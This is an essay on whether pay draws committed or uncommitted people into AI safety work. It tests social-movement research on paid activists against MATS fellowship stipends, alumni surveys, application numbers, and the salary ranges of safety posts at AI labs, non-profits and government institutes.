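In 1973 the political scientist James Q. Wilson distinguished three kinds of incentive. Material incentives are rewards with a monetary value, such as wages. Solidary incentives come from the company of other people, and purposive incentives from the satisfaction of serving a worthwhile cause. An AI safety fellow may receive a stipend, a house shared with friends and the sense of helping to prevent a disaster. If these rewards add up, more of one can make up for less of another, so a salary might bring in people with little belief in the cause.

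### Movements run on outside money

In *The Trend of Social Movements in America*, McCarthy and Zald (1973) set out to explain why the 1960s seemed full of activism when they found little sign that ordinary Americans were taking part much more than before. Voter turnout was close to its level in the 1950s, and in 1962 more than half of adults still belonged to no voluntary association.

Money had grown much faster, with foundations, churches, government and private donors paying more people to work on causes. The federal legal services programme for the poor, for example, grew from $25 million in 1966 to $42 million in 1969. McCarthy and Zald wrote that full-time work for social change had required "saintliness" in the 1930s, but that a committed person could increasingly make a career of it "without financial sacrifice".

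They called the result the professional social movement. It has full-time leaders, gets much of its money from outside the group it claims to speak for, and has few or no active members. One of their examples is the Citizens' Board of Inquiry into Hunger and Malnutrition, whose trained staff used money from foundations and a trade union to bring hunger to national attention through a report and television coverage. Hungry Americans had no part in running or funding it.

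Much of AI safety looks like this, with paid staff, a few large donors and hardly any members. But its staff and donors belong to the group they want to protect, because a catastrophe would harm everyone. The laboratories also employ safety staff, but their money comes from investors and customers rather than from supporters of the cause. Oliver's term "institutional activist" may suit some of these staff. She used it for people whose job serves a movement's goals although their employer is not part of the movement. They must also identify with the movement, know its members and take part outside work, so a researcher who sees the job as ordinary engineering wouldn't count.

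Outside money can make a movement unstable. McCarthy and Zald expected funders' interests to change and staff to follow the grants between organisations, or into government and universities. They also suggested that the definition of a problem would expand to fit the funds available for solving it.

Later researchers doubted that outside money was the main cause of activism. Jenkins (1983) argued in *Resource mobilization theory and the study of social movements* that how well a group is organised matters most. Kleidman (1994) compared three American peace campaigns between 1936 and 1986 in *Volunteer Activism and Professionalism in Social-Movement Organizations*, and found that paid professionals could discourage volunteers, take over their work or help them do more, usually in some combination. Andrews and Edwards (2011) compared local organisations and found that those with both volunteers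 and professionals reported more success at mobilising people than those with only one.

### Oliver's test

Oliver noticed that two traditions in sociology made opposite predictions about paid activists. One assumes that incentives add up, so a salary can make up for a weaker belief in the cause, and paid activists should be less committed than volunteers who do the same work. Paid activists may also have fewer ties to the community they serve, because an employer can hire them from anywhere.

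In the older tradition, commitment grows with experience. A person goes to a meeting, then helps with a campaign and makes friends there, and eventually wants to do the work full time. On this view, paid activists are former volunteers who became more involved than the rest, so they should be at least as committed as people who still volunteer.

To compare the two, Oliver surveyed people at the 1979 convention of the National Association of Neighborhoods, a coalition of American groups working on issues such as housing, crime and local services. She received 179 questionnaires, from about 30% of those who had signed in. Of the 173 people who gave their occupation, 75 earned their living from neighbourhood activism, 66 had other paid jobs and 32 had no paid job. Nearly all the organisations that employed these activists relied on government or foundation money.

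In the questionnaire, Oliver measured integration by asking people, for instance, how many neighbours they knew, whether they had relatives nearby and how often they worked in elections. The measures of commitment were their political views, their part in earlier movements and the share of adult life they had spent as neighbourhood activists.

| Measure | Prediction if pay replaces commitment | Prediction if the committed seek paid posts | Oliver's result |
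| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ties to neighbourhood and local politics | Weaker among paid activists | At least as strong | No difference once she allowed for other factors |
| Political views | Paid activists less ideological | Paid activists more ideological | Paid activists further left |
| Share of adult life spent as an activist | No clear prediction | Longer among paid activists | Longer among paid activists |
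| Views on neighbourhood issues | Paid activists less committed | Paid activists at least as committed | No difference |

Paid and unpaid activists differed modestly. On a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, being paid correlated at 0.22 with left-wing views and at 0.23 with the share of adult life spent in activism. The strongest correlation, 0.30, was with having turned 18 in the 1960s. Of the activists aged 28 to 32, 69% were paid, compared with 36% of those aged 38 to 42. The younger group were choosing careers when money for activism was growing quickly. Older people with the same politics and experience were much less likely to be paid, and Oliver thought most had already settled into other work.

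She concluded that money limits how many people can be full-time activists but is not what motivates them. Committed people look for ways to make a living from the cause, and many succeed if funding is available when they are choosing a career.

### How far to trust the result

Oliver warned that people who attend a national convention and fill in a questionnaire represent only themselves. But one likely bias in her sample strengthens her result. Many volunteers would have had to attend in their own time, while paid staff may have gone as part of their job. The volunteers at the convention were therefore probably keener than most, yet the paid activists still had longer records of activism and stronger political views.

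This evidence has other weaknesses. A salary makes it easier to stay active for years, so the paid activists' longer records may partly result from being paid. The survey missed paid staff who had lost interest and left. Left-wing politics is an indirect measure of commitment to neighbourhoods, and the two groups did not differ on the movement's own issues. Oliver thought that the paid activists' real commitment was to the larger causes of the 1960s.

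She also did not report what anyone earned. Her data can show that a group of paid activists was as committed as a group of volunteers, but not how doubling the paid group's salaries would have affected them. The effect of higher salaries is closer to what people in AI safety have argued about.

### What each prediction implies for AI safety

If Oliver is right, most AI safety staff should have been involved before anyone paid them, perhaps by running a student group or doing a research project in the evenings. If pay replaces commitment, many should have known little about the subject until they saw a well-paid job. The evidence so far leans towards Oliver, since most applicants to the Long-Term Future Fund heard of it through effective altruists or training programmes. But employers also prefer candidates who have already published something on AI safety, so staff would have a record of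 unpaid work even if many did it to get the job.

The lowest stipend a fellow would accept is a more direct test, because people who mainly want to do the work should take a post for well below their usual pay.

The two predictions are fairly similar about what happens when funding falls. People who came for the money would leave, but so would many committed people, because they have to pay rent. What they do next is better evidence of why they joined. A committed person would probably apply elsewhere in the field, take a lower salary or keep doing the work in the evenings, while someone who came for the pay would have no reason to prefer another safety job over other work.

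There was a large fall in funding in November 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran FTX, had intended to give away nearly all of his wealth. That May, *Effective altruism and the current funding situation* (MacAskill, 2022) cited an estimate of $24 billion for his fortune. The associated Future Fund had hoped to grant between $100 million and $1 billion that year. On Stephen McAleese's estimates, the field still grew over the next three years, so there was no lasting exodus. However, other donors kept paying, and the total can rise even if many people leave. Tracing the people whose grants disappeared would be a better test, but nobody seems to have published such a study.

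Oliver's result about age may also explain why people in the field tend to be young. A worried 24-year-old in 2022 could choose AI safety as a first career, while an equally worried 45-year-old would have had to leave an existing one. This explanation doesn't depend on marriage or children.

### The dispute over generous pay

Effective altruism was short of money in its early years. MacAskill, one of its founders, recalls a dozen people working in the basement of an estate agent's office in Oxford, on starting salaries of £15,000 a year. By 2022 its donors had promised billions, and many members were uneasy about how freely the movement was spending.

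Rosenfeld (2022), in *Free-spending EA might be a big problem for optics and epistemics*, thought most of the spending was worthwhile but worried about its effect on people's judgement. He imagined a student who reads a free book about effective altruism and then learns that organisations will pay for her time and fly her to conferences if she starts a university group. She has little reason to look hard for flaws in the ideas. Rosenfeld had met several organisers who weren't convinced of longtermism, the view that improving the far future should be a leading priority, but went along with it because money was available.

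Another argument is that pay affects who joins. MacAskill describes frugality as a costly signal, because living on rice and beans is easier for someone who really cares than for someone who is pretending. On this argument, having to make a sacrifice to join screened out most people who did not believe in the cause. *The dangers of high salaries within EA organisations* makes this case about pay, though it supports salaries that cover the needs of staff and their families and objects mainly to pay well above that. An organiser who commented on Rosenfeld's essay trusted the typical new community-builder much less than the typical earlier one, because the work had become comfortable.

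Defenders of higher pay reply that frugality also screens out people the movement needs. MacAskill writes that very few people want to live on rice and beans forever, and that the early movement mostly attracted those who did not mind. A reader of Rosenfeld's essay added that frugality had put off people from poor families, people with dependants and people who wanted an ordinary middle-class life. These are largely the people biographical availability predicts will stay away, so a good salary may do more to attract a committed parent than an unattached graduate.

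Low pay may also be a poor test of belief. A commenter on *The dangers of high salaries within EA organisations* observed that many people from the wider charity sector would accept a low salary without being committed to effective altruism. *A framework for thinking about the EA labor market* makes the economic argument that employers who hold wages down tend to create their own shortages, so organisations that can't find the right people should consider paying more.

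The evidence on both sides is mostly anecdotal. One person who had hired for such jobs, commenting on Rosenfeld's essay, wrote that candidates asked why the salary was so high less often than they asked why it was not higher if the work was so important. But anyone put off by a high salary may never have applied. MacAskill reports that the Future Fund rejected over 95% of applications in an open call, which suggests that opportunists could not easily get a grant.

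However, a funder that rejects almost everyone gives applicants a strong reason to agree with it, which could distort the judgement even of people who care deeply about the cause. Oliver similarly thought that neighbourhood activists took up the work out of conviction, but that those who depended on outside sponsors might choose projects to suit the sponsors. A good record of unpaid work therefore doesn't guarantee independence. MacAskill's partial remedy was to have many funders with different views, and FTX's collapse removed one of the largest. He also suspected that deference to people thought to be clever did more harm than money did. *Pay risk evaluators in cash, not equity* (2024) raises a similar worry about AI laboratories, and objects to paying people in company shares to decide whether the company's models are safe.

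### A salary below the market rate

According to a comment under *Jobs at EA organizations are overpaid, here is why*, EA organisations generally pay more than other non-profits but less than many of their staff could earn elsewhere. Suppose an engineer turns down $150,000 at a technology company for a safety job at $90,000. She sacrifices $60,000 a year, but the $90,000 salary is still an incentive compared with doing the same work unpaid.

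Let V be the amount of money that doing safety work is worth to her, apart from her pay. She will accept if

90,000 + V ≥ 150,000

so V must be at least $60,000. If the salary rose to $130,000, a V of $20,000 would be enough. The raise would attract engineers who care less about AI safety, as critics of high pay expect, but would not make her care any less.

For someone whose best alternative pays $80,000, the same $90,000 job is a raise, and V could be zero. Taking a job at a given salary can therefore require great commitment from one applicant and none from another. This also makes it hard to judge people's motives from the salary they ask for. A commenter on *Remuneration in effective altruism* said they would doubt the seriousness of anyone who insisted on $150,000, but a person who could earn $400,000 elsewhere would still be giving up a great deal.

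People also need enough to live on. An applicant with no savings and living costs of $40,000 can't work for $20,000, however high V is. Raising that salary to $40,000 would let in people who lack money rather than commitment. Raising it from $90,000 to $130,000 would mostly attract people with better-paid alternatives. Both sides of the dispute can therefore be right about different ranges of pay, though the ranges overlap because a parent supporting a family in San Francisco may need $90,000 or more.

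The effect of higher pay also depends on whether the number of posts can grow. If higher pay brings in senior researchers who can supervise others, the field can take on more people, including committed ones. If the number of posts is fixed, a skilled applicant with little interest in safety may take the place of a less skilled one who cares about it. AI safety has a shortage of supervisors and many rejected junior applicants, so higher salaries make more sense for senior posts than for entry-level ones.

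Oliver's data allow a small test of this reasoning. She assumed that graduates could earn more outside the movement than other activists, so graduates who worked in it for pay should have been more committed than other paid activists. On her scale from 1 (conservative) to 4 (radical), paid activists with degrees averaged 3.12 and those without degrees averaged 2.53. The gap among volunteers was about half as large and not statistically significant. She considered this consistent with the idea that some paid activists made a sacrifice, but not strong confirmation of it. Education may also move people to the left for reasons unrelated to sacrifice.

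A safety organisation could run a better test on its own staff by asking what each person could have earned elsewhere when they joined and how much unpaid AI safety work they had already done. If below-market salaries select for commitment, the people who gave up the most pay should have done the most unpaid work.

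## Fellowship stipends and the cost of entering the field

MATS, a research fellowship in Berkeley, pays its fellows because it thinks a lack of money keeps some promising researchers out of AI safety. It has asked former fellows how small a stipend they would have accepted. Their answers are the field's closest thing to a test of whether pay brings people in, but they don't cover people who stayed away.

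### What a fellowship pays for

For summer 2026, MATS offered fellows $15,000 for 12 weeks, or $5,000 a month, plus housing, meals, travel and $12,000 for computing (rented time on the machines that train and run models). It raised the stipend that August. According to MATS's *Frequently asked questions*, fellows who start in January 2027 will get $1,600 a week, or $19,200 in all, and may owe tax on it. *MATS Winter 2027 applications are now open* lists a computing budget of up to $16,000 a month for technical fellows, which over the whole programme would be two and a half times their stipend. Anyone doing the same research alone would also have to find the money for computing.

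Other programmes pay more. Anthropic advertised $3,850 a week, or £2,310 in Britain, for fellows who started in May and July 2026. Constellation, an AI safety research centre in Berkeley, pays $8,400 a month through its *Astra Fellowship*.

| Programme | Stipend | Same rate over a full year | Length | Other support |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MATS, summer 2026 | $15,000 in total | $65,000 | 12 weeks | Housing, meals, travel, $12,000 for computing |
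| MATS, winter 2027 | $1,600 a week | $83,200 | 12 weeks | Housing, weekday meals, travel, up to $16,000 a month for computing |
| Anthropic, 2026 | $3,850 a week | $200,200 | 4 months | Workspace, benefits, about $15,000 a month for computing |
| Astra | $8,400 a month | $100,800 | 5 months | Workspace, shared meals, visa help, about $15,000 a month for computing |

None of the three requires earlier work on AI safety. Anthropic doesn't ask for machine learning experience either. It planned its pilot for 10 to 15 fellows and has taken more than 200 since early 2025.

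A career grant instead goes to an individual, who proposes a project to a funder and can usually do the work from anywhere. MATS fellows who wanted to continue their research after the programme usually got this money from the Long-Term Future Fund. In early 2024, 42 of them applied and 30 got a grant. Others applied to Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. MATS made outside funding one of the conditions for staying on, partly because funders gave an independent opinion of the research. MATS now arranges the money itself, and fellows who win an extension get $7,680 a month for six to twelve months.

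### What MATS alumni would have accepted

In summer 2023, MATS fellows received $40 an hour. MATS then surveyed its alumni about their reservation stipend, the lowest stipend at which they would still have taken part. The average was $2,160 a month, or $13.50 an hour for a 40-hour week, about a third of what fellows had received. Of those surveyed, 35% would have taken part without a stipend, and the average among the rest was $3,486 a month.

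MATS cut the rate to $30 an hour for winter 2023–24, or $4,800 for four weeks, which would have satisfied 85% of the alumni. MATS estimated that the saving paid for about 18 more fellows, in a cohort of 63. This looks about right. Ten weeks cost $12,000 per fellow at the new rate and would have cost $16,000 at the old one, so the money for 63 stipends would have paid for only 47, a difference of 16. MATS's figure may also include savings on the month of paid training that some fellows did beforehand. The new programme was two weeks longer than the last, so the total each fellow received fell only from $12,800 to $12,000.

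Some alumni said they had named such low figures because they had savings, other funding or a job to return to, or because they had taken the free housing and food into account. Others had expected to earn little while changing careers. One who would have come unpaid still thought the stipend was useful because it showed that MATS wanted serious people, not only recent graduates with nothing else to do.

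The third who would have come unpaid fit Oliver's finding that paid activists tend to be committed already. But a fellowship also helps people's careers. In 2025 MATS asked alumni how the programme had helped them, and 123 chose to reply. The most common answers were better research or technical skills (32 people), a stronger CV (30), professional connections (24) and a mentor's reference (21). Anthropic reports that over 35% of its past fellows went on to join the company full time. Someone who cares only moderately about AI safety might work unpaid for three months to get a reference that leads to a highly paid job. The alumni's answers don't distinguish such people from those who are deeply committed to AI safety.

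Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, trained his prospective MATS fellows remotely for a month before choosing which of them to take. That winter 14 more people joined as unpaid auditors, knowing that they could not go on to the fellowship. They evidently valued the teaching enough to give up some evenings. MATS also let them do the demanding research project at the end, which meant weeks of unpaid work, but as far as it knows none did. We can't tell whether a stipend or a chance of a place would have changed that.

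### Why the answers can't show who stayed away

MATS pointed out that its survey covered only alumni, for whom the stipend had been enough. The survey left out anyone who had not joined because they needed more than $40 an hour.

For example, suppose 200 people would make good fellows, and their reservation stipends are spread evenly between nothing and $12,800 a month. MATS offers $6,400, so half of them come, and a survey of those 100 finds an average reservation stipend of $3,200. If the 100 who stayed away had never existed, the survey would have found the same average. The survey results therefore can't show whether the stipend kept out half of the candidates or none of them.

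The survey is more informative about cuts. Because 15% of the alumni would have refused $4,800 a month, MATS could expect to lose about that share of the kind of people it had been getting. Plenty of other applicants could have filled their places, but the 15% may have differed from the rest, since people with a mortgage, a child or a well-paid job are the most likely to need more money. MATS heard of one person who did not apply because the stipend was too low, but argued that there would always be someone like that whatever it paid.

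Hindsight may also have lowered the alumni's answers, because applicants don't know how the programme will turn out and may be less willing to leave a job for it.

Asking people who never joined would give a better answer. MATS could ask everyone who starts an application for the lowest stipend they would accept, or ask people who turn down an offer why they did. For summer 2026 it made 126 offers for about 120 places, so it can't have expected many refusals. This suggests that most people put off by the terms had dropped out before the offer stage.

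### Five times the applications at nearly the same stipend

MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* reports 429 applicants for winter 2023–24 and 2,203 for summer 2026. The stipend barely changed over the same period, so it can't explain the fivefold rise. An older edition of MATS's *Frequently Asked Questions* offered $14,400 for 12 weeks, or $30 an hour, and the $15,000 for summer 2026 comes to $31.25 an hour.

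Those two numbers also overstate the growth, because they compare a winter with a summer, and each winter has fewer applicants than the summers on either side of it. MATS counts 878 completed applications for winter 2024–25, 1,454 for summer 2025 and 1,296 for winter 2025–26. Between winter 2023–24 and winter 2025–26, applications tripled from 429 to 1,296.

MATS found that the share of applicants enrolled in a course stayed within a fairly narrow band. If students with free summers caused the summer peaks, as biographical availability would predict, that share should have jumped every summer. The peaks may instead occur because the winter dates are more awkward for applicants.

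The jump in applicants between 2025 and 2026 may come from the way MATS counted them. Someone from MATS, writing under *the bar at MATS has raised every program for 4 years now*, gave the acceptance rate for summer 2025 as 4.3% of those who entered the first stage, or about 7% of those who finished every stage. If both percentages describe the same fellows and the 1,454 applicants counted for 2025 were those who finished every stage, then between 2,200 and 2,500 people entered the first stage that year. In 2026 MATS moved to one central form, which most people finished in an hour or two, and counted everyone who completed it. So as many people may have wanted to join MATS in summer 2025 as in summer 2026.

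A shorter application form saves applicants time, though not money. In winter 2023–24, some mentors set long tasks as part of the application. Neel Nanda asked for about ten hours' work on a small open problem. Applicants in 2026 could spend one evening registering their interest, and only those who passed the early stages had to do much more.

Several other changes may have contributed to the rise. By 2026 thousands of rejected applicants could try again, and MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that 569 of that summer's applicants had done so. MATS had also opened tracks in policy and technical governance, where it had no mentors in 2023–24. It had more successful alumni and almost twice as many places, and AI was in the news far more. If graduates had more trouble finding ordinary software jobs, the same stipend would also have looked better to them. I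 can't see a way to divide the rise among these causes with the data MATS has published, but the amount of the stipend is the one candidate we can nearly rule out.

### Places and price

More applicants lead to more recruits only if there are places for them. MATS first took open applications in summer 2022 and accepted 33% of applicants. It accepted 15% for winter 2023–24 and 5.7% for summer 2026.

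| Stage, summer 2026 | People | Share of applicants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% |
| Passed the first screening | 1,991 | 90.4% |
| Reached review by mentors | 804 | 36.5% |
| Invited to a work test or interview, or ranked | 519 | 23.6% |
| Ranked by at least one research group | 189 | 8.6% |
| Received an offer | 126 | 5.7% |

The 63 people who were ranked but received no offer went onto a waiting list. For every two offers, there was one more person whom a mentor wanted to work with. In this programme at least, the number of places limits entry more than the stipend does.

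Different things have limited the number of MATS places over the years. In winter 2023–24 it was money, and MATS turned away people its mentors wanted. The next winter, *MATS mentor selection* reports, it took only 77 fellows, fewer than it had hoped, because it had trouble bringing in more mentors and fellows. Mentors' time is limited even when there is enough money. Of the mentors MATS surveyed in 2023–24, 95% said that another fellow would take time away from their own projects. More recently, MATS has had plenty of volunteer mentors but has been selective about whose research it supports, accepting only 27% of them for winter 2025–26.

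When a budget is fixed, a higher stipend can reduce the number of people entering the field. This was the reasoning behind the 2023 cut, and the August 2026 rise would have reduced intake if MATS had not also had more to spend. MATS did not explain the rise in its announcement, but it may have been competing with Anthropic and Constellation for the same applicants.

The link between donors' money and the cost of joining is less obvious than the argument from low cost assumes. The money clearly helped the field grow by paying for more mentors' projects, housing and computing. MATS's *Summer 2026* describes a cohort of 120, its largest, and that autumn MATS began running three programmes a year. But MATS could probably have filled those places at a much lower stipend. If a third of the 2026 applicants would have come unpaid, as a third of the 2023 alumni said they would have, that is over 700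 people for 120 places. A lower stipend would probably have brought in a different 120, though, so the size of the stipend affects who joins.

### A student, an engineer and an engineer with a child

A software engineer might give up a salary like the nearly $200,000 a year that Amazon offered Matthew Khoriaty, which comes to about $46,000 over twelve weeks. The other figures below are invented for the example. The engineer without children rents out her flat for $2,000 a month while she is away. The engineer with a child keeps the family home, and the parent who stays behind pays $1,500 a month for extra childcare. The student lives with her parents and would otherwise have earned nothing that summer. The sums leave out tax and use MATS's summer 2026 stipend.

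| | Student | Engineer | Engineer with a child |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stipend | $15,000 | $15,000 | $15,000 |
| Pay given up | $0 | −$46,000 | −$46,000 |
| Rent received | $0 | $6,000 | $0 |
| Extra childcare | $0 | $0 | −$4,500 |
| Net gain or loss | $15,000 | −$25,000 | −$35,500 |

All three receive the same $15,000 stipend, but it affects their decisions very differently. The student comes out ahead regardless, and if she is like a third of the MATS alumni, she would have come without a stipend, so the money doesn't change her decision. The engineer without children recovers about a third of her lost pay. The parent would need a stipend of over $50,000 to break even. The 2027 rate adds $4,200 for each of them, but the parent would still lose more than $31,000.

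A flat stipend therefore offsets the cost of joining most fully for people who give up the least to join. This is partly how it should be, because a student whose parents can't support her may need the summer's wages to get through the following year, and the stipend may decide whether she can join. But it does little for the people whom biographical availability predicts will stay away.

MATS's own records fit this. In winter 2023–24, 48% of its fellows were studying for a degree. When asked what they would have done that winter without MATS, 21% said they would have worked at a technology company outside alignment, and 13% said they would have taken classes. Another 24% would have done alignment research on their own and 13% with a mentor, so the programme paid more than a third of fellows for work they expected to do anyway. MATS organised social outings for groups it considered underrepresented,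 including older fellows. These figures cover only fellows, not all applicants, so they can't show that the stipend produced this mix.

Anthropic's stipend of $3,850 a week comes to $46,200 over 12 weeks, almost exactly the pay the engineer gives up, though she may still lose her shares and seniority. If stipends affect who joins, Anthropic's fellows should include more people who left well-paid jobs than MATS's do. Both programmes must have the data to check this, since applicants submit their employment histories.

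A programme could also vary what it pays. Cutting each stipend in a cohort of 120 from $15,000 to $10,000 would free $600,000 for people with larger losses. The parent in the example would then be $40,500 short, so the fund could bring about 15 such parents up to break-even. An allowance for dependants would cost far less. It would also be easier to justify than paying people more for having had a high salary, which would strike many fellows as unfair and lead some to exaggerate what they were giving up.

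### What stipends leave in place

Some people can't take up a fellowship even with a stipend. MATS and Astra both expect fellows to work full time and in person. For the winter 2027 programme, MATS sends offers in early to mid-November and starts on 19 January, which leaves about two months to resign from a job, arrange housing and get a visa. A tenant can do that, but someone whose partner has a job and whose child is halfway through a school year may not be able to, however large the stipend. Neither MATS nor Constellation lists childcare among its benefits.

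Visas matter because about half of MATS fellows come from outside the United States. MATS provides J-1 exchange visitor visas for fellows in Berkeley. Those who can't get one may be able to work from its London office, but MATS gives no visa support there. Fellows on a J-1 must participate full time, so a foreign parent who needs shorter hours has to work remotely or already have the right to work in Britain. Constellation helps with J-1 and student visas and has a second base in London for fellows who already live in the UK.

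Fellows also risk unemployment when the programme ends. In recent cohorts, about 80% of those who applied for MATS's extension got one, but after that they need a job or a grant. MATS followed up with the 36 fellows who had extended their stay in spring 2024, five months after they finished. Of the 18 who answered, 11 worked full time on AI safety and three had no job. Most of those who had hoped to join a leading laboratory had failed to. One had joined a laboratory in a technical post unrelated to safety.

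An engineer who resigns to take a fellowship has to count the risk of unemployment afterwards in her costs. If she has the same one-in-six chance of five months without pay, her expected loss at a salary of $200,000 a year is about $14,000, on top of the $25,000 in the table. She could reduce it by returning to ordinary software work, which the three unemployed alumni may not have wanted to do. The odds are only a rough estimate because they come from 18 people, and the outlook may have improved since. *MATS Winter 2027 applications are now open* reports that 75% of pre-2026 alumni work in AI safety or security, and Constellation says that over 80% of Astra's first cohort have full-time posts in the field. Both figures are the programmes' own counts, and they include people who would have found such work without any fellowship.

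Applying also takes unpaid time, and about 94 in every 100 applicants are turned down. For winter 2027, MATS tells applicants to set aside a few hours for the first form. Those who advance in the main technical track then take a coding assessment of three to five hours, followed by whatever tests and interviews the mentors choose. If the 804 people who reached mentor review in summer 2026 each spent ten hours applying, and the others spent two, the applicants together put in about 86 hours of unpaid work for each offer, nearly all of it by people who were turned down.

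A parent with a full-time job has few free evenings. Personal constraints therefore probably screen out some people at this stage, before anyone has seen the applicant's name, and the protest surveys also suggest looking for their effect here. Having to reapply makes this worse. MATS encourages rejected candidates to try again and routinely accepts people who have applied many times. It found that returning applicants do better than first-timers, mostly because more of them get through the early stages. This rewards persistence, which is easier for someone who can treat each round as practice than for someone who has to negotiate each round with a spouse and an employer.

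### Part-time, remote and mid-career routes

MATS will cut the commitment from 40 hours a week to 20, and halve the stipend, for "exceptionally strong candidates with significant concurrent responsibilities". It decides on remote work case by case, mostly based on the mentor's preference, and mentions family obligations as a reason to request it. Constellation considers remote fellows only in rare cases.

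Under these rules, a parent who can manage only 20 hours must be exceptional to get a place, while an unattached applicant need only be good enough for a full-time one. Reed's objection that organisations create some of the constraints they blame on people's lives applies fairly directly here. But MATS has the rule because it regards daily contact with other fellows and the wider community as a core part of the programme, and the alumni who credited MATS with their professional connections would presumably agree. A fellow who works from home gets the stipend and the mentor but misses many of the friendships and contacts that seem to matter so much for staying in the field.

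There is little evidence on how remote fellows do. Five of the 63 MATS fellows in winter 2023–24 took part entirely remotely. In the extension that followed, almost half worked remotely, mainly for visa and personal reasons. About three-quarters of all fellows in the extension published their results in some form. MATS didn't report separate results for remote fellows, but the overall share could hardly have been that high if they usually published nothing. The extension fellows had already spent ten weeks with MATS, most of them in person, so they had made contacts before any of them went home.

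SPAR and AI Safety Camp, two of the programmes Garg compared, run remotely and part time, so people can take part without leaving a job. They require less of a newcomer than MATS does, but they replace less income. There seem to be no published figures on whether they attract more parents or older people, or on how many of their participants go on to full-time work. Such figures would show whether remote, part-time programmes reach people whom a stipend does not.

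MATS launched a Residency for people in mid-career in August 2026. It lasts 6 to 24 months and takes up to 30 people a year. One track is for academics, policy researchers and senior industry researchers who need time to build a record in AI safety. Another offers a two-year staff researcher post to people who want an alternative to a doctorate or a temporary university job. The longer term makes leaving a secure job less risky than it would be for a 12-week summer contract.

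The Residency's track for people changing fields is meant for those who already have a research record, so a 40-year-old engineer who has only built products would have to qualify some other way. The Residency also has only 30 places a year, while the main fellowship took 120 people in a single summer. The first residents start in early 2027.

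## Salaries, unvested shares and the cost of leaving

Fellows who want to stay in the field after their stipends run out need jobs, and the best-paid jobs are at the companies that build the most capable models. Outsiders can compare the pay fairly easily because California law requires most employers to include a salary range in job advertisements.

### Safety and other research at the same company

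OpenAI often pays safety researchers on the same scale as the researchers who make its models more capable. The pay range for *Researcher, Agent Safety, Training and Evaluations* was the same as for a research post outside safety. *Researcher, Misalignment Research* (2026) had the same range as *Research Engineer/Research Scientist, RL/Reasoning*, a post on the team behind the company's reasoning models. But the range was lower for *Researcher, Alignment CoT Monitorability*, which involves studying whether people can catch misbehaviour by reading a model's reasoning, than for *Researcher, Training*, which involves designing the company's main models.

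The January 2026 version of Anthropic's job listing *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* had a lower salary range than its *Research Engineer, Pre-training*, a job on the first stage of training, when a model learns from a huge body of data. By March, the Alignment Science range went up to $500,000, much closer to the top of the range in Anthropic's *Research Engineer, Pretraining Scaling*.

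| Company | Safety post | Salary range | Other research post | Salary range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Agent safety | $380,000–$500,000 | Post outside safety | $380,000–$500,000 |
| OpenAI | Misalignment | $295,000–$445,000 | Reasoning | $295,000–$445,000 |
| OpenAI | Monitoring of reasoning | $250,000–$445,000 | Training | $300,000–$600,000 |
| Anthropic | Alignment science, January 2026 | $315,000–$340,000 | Pre-training | $340,000–$425,000 |
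| Anthropic | Alignment science, March 2026 | $350,000–$500,000 | Pretraining scaling | $315,000–$560,000 |

The midpoints of the safety salary ranges average $382,000, about 8% below the $416,000 average for the other ranges. The pairs are only roughly matched and the dates differ, so a gap this small could depend on which jobs were open. Both companies also give employees shares, but the advertisements don't list how many. At the prices investors now pay for AI companies, the shares may well be worth more than the salary.

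A researcher who moves from reasoning to misalignment at OpenAI therefore gives up little or no salary, and presumably keeps any shares. An engineer with an offer like Matthew Khoriaty's from Amazon, at nearly $200,000, would earn about $95,000 more even at the bottom of the misalignment range. A doctoral student would gain far more if they could get the job, though Anthropic asks its alignment candidates for significant engineering experience and some experience of AI research.

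Safety posts can also pay well compared with AI jobs elsewhere. The job board Fast AI Jobs lists Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment* (2026) at $350,000 and gives a median of $300,000 for 89 research engineer salaries. The median covers only employers who publish their pay, so the comparison is rough.

### Non-profits and governments

In April 2025 METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models, offered researchers between $158,000 and $276,000. Its summer 2026 job posting, *Member of Technical Staff, Evaluation Execution*, listed a range of $286,000 to $503,000. The two posts differ, which may account for part of the rise, but METR now describes its base salaries as "competitive with top AI labs" on its *Careers* page. Its benefits include a pension contribution of up to 8% of salary and 21 weeks of parental leave, but no shares, since a non-profit has none to give. A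 researcher who moves from an AI lab to METR would therefore earn roughly the same salary but could give up a large part of their total pay.

If METR still has the hiring trouble Beth Barnes complained of, something other than base pay is keeping researchers away, and the lack of shares may be part of the reason.

Tax filings give a more modest picture of non-profit pay, though they lag by a year or two and name only officers and the best-paid staff. METR's highest salary in 2024 was $243,560, according to ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*. Including money that some staff received from a related organisation, the highest total was about $268,000. Lucidodata's *Center for AI Safety Inc* lists $192,000 for a research engineer and $213,000 for a policy lead in 2024.

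Filings in ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc* show that Nate Soares earned $66,250 as the institute's executive director in 2015 and $236,614 as its president in 2024. Prices rose by about a third over those years, so his pay more than doubled in real terms. In 2015 a good programmer would probably have had to take a pay cut to run the institute.

Rising pay like this could help explain the field's growth, but pay in the rest of AI has also risen, which offsets part of the effect. METR's raise lowered the cost of joining much more for a web developer whose pay had hardly changed than for a researcher at a laboratory that was also raising salaries.

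Governments pay the least. The UK AI Security Institute advertised technical posts at roughly £65,000 to £145,000 in 2024 and 2025, much of it as an allowance on top of ordinary civil service pay. Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science, London* (2026) had a range of £250,000 to £270,000. In the United States, the general pay scale for federal employees stopped at $195,200 in 2025, less than the bottom of any laboratory range in the table above.

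The next table uses midpoints for moves between research posts, and the top of the institute's range for the move into the British government.

| Move | Change in yearly salary | Shares |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Software engineer on $200,000 to misalignment research at OpenAI | Up by $95,000 or more | Gains them |
| Reasoning to misalignment research, both at OpenAI | None | Probably keeps them |
| Training to monitoring of reasoning, both at OpenAI | Down by about $100,000 | Probably keeps them |
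| Alignment science at Anthropic to METR | Down by about $30,000 | Loses unvested shares and gets no new ones |
| Alignment science at Anthropic in London to the UK institute | Down by £105,000 to £125,000 | Loses unvested shares and gets no new ones |

The government job that costs an Anthropic employee more than £100,000 a year would probably leave a postdoctoral researcher at a British university better off financially.

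### Laboratory safety posts as ordinary employment

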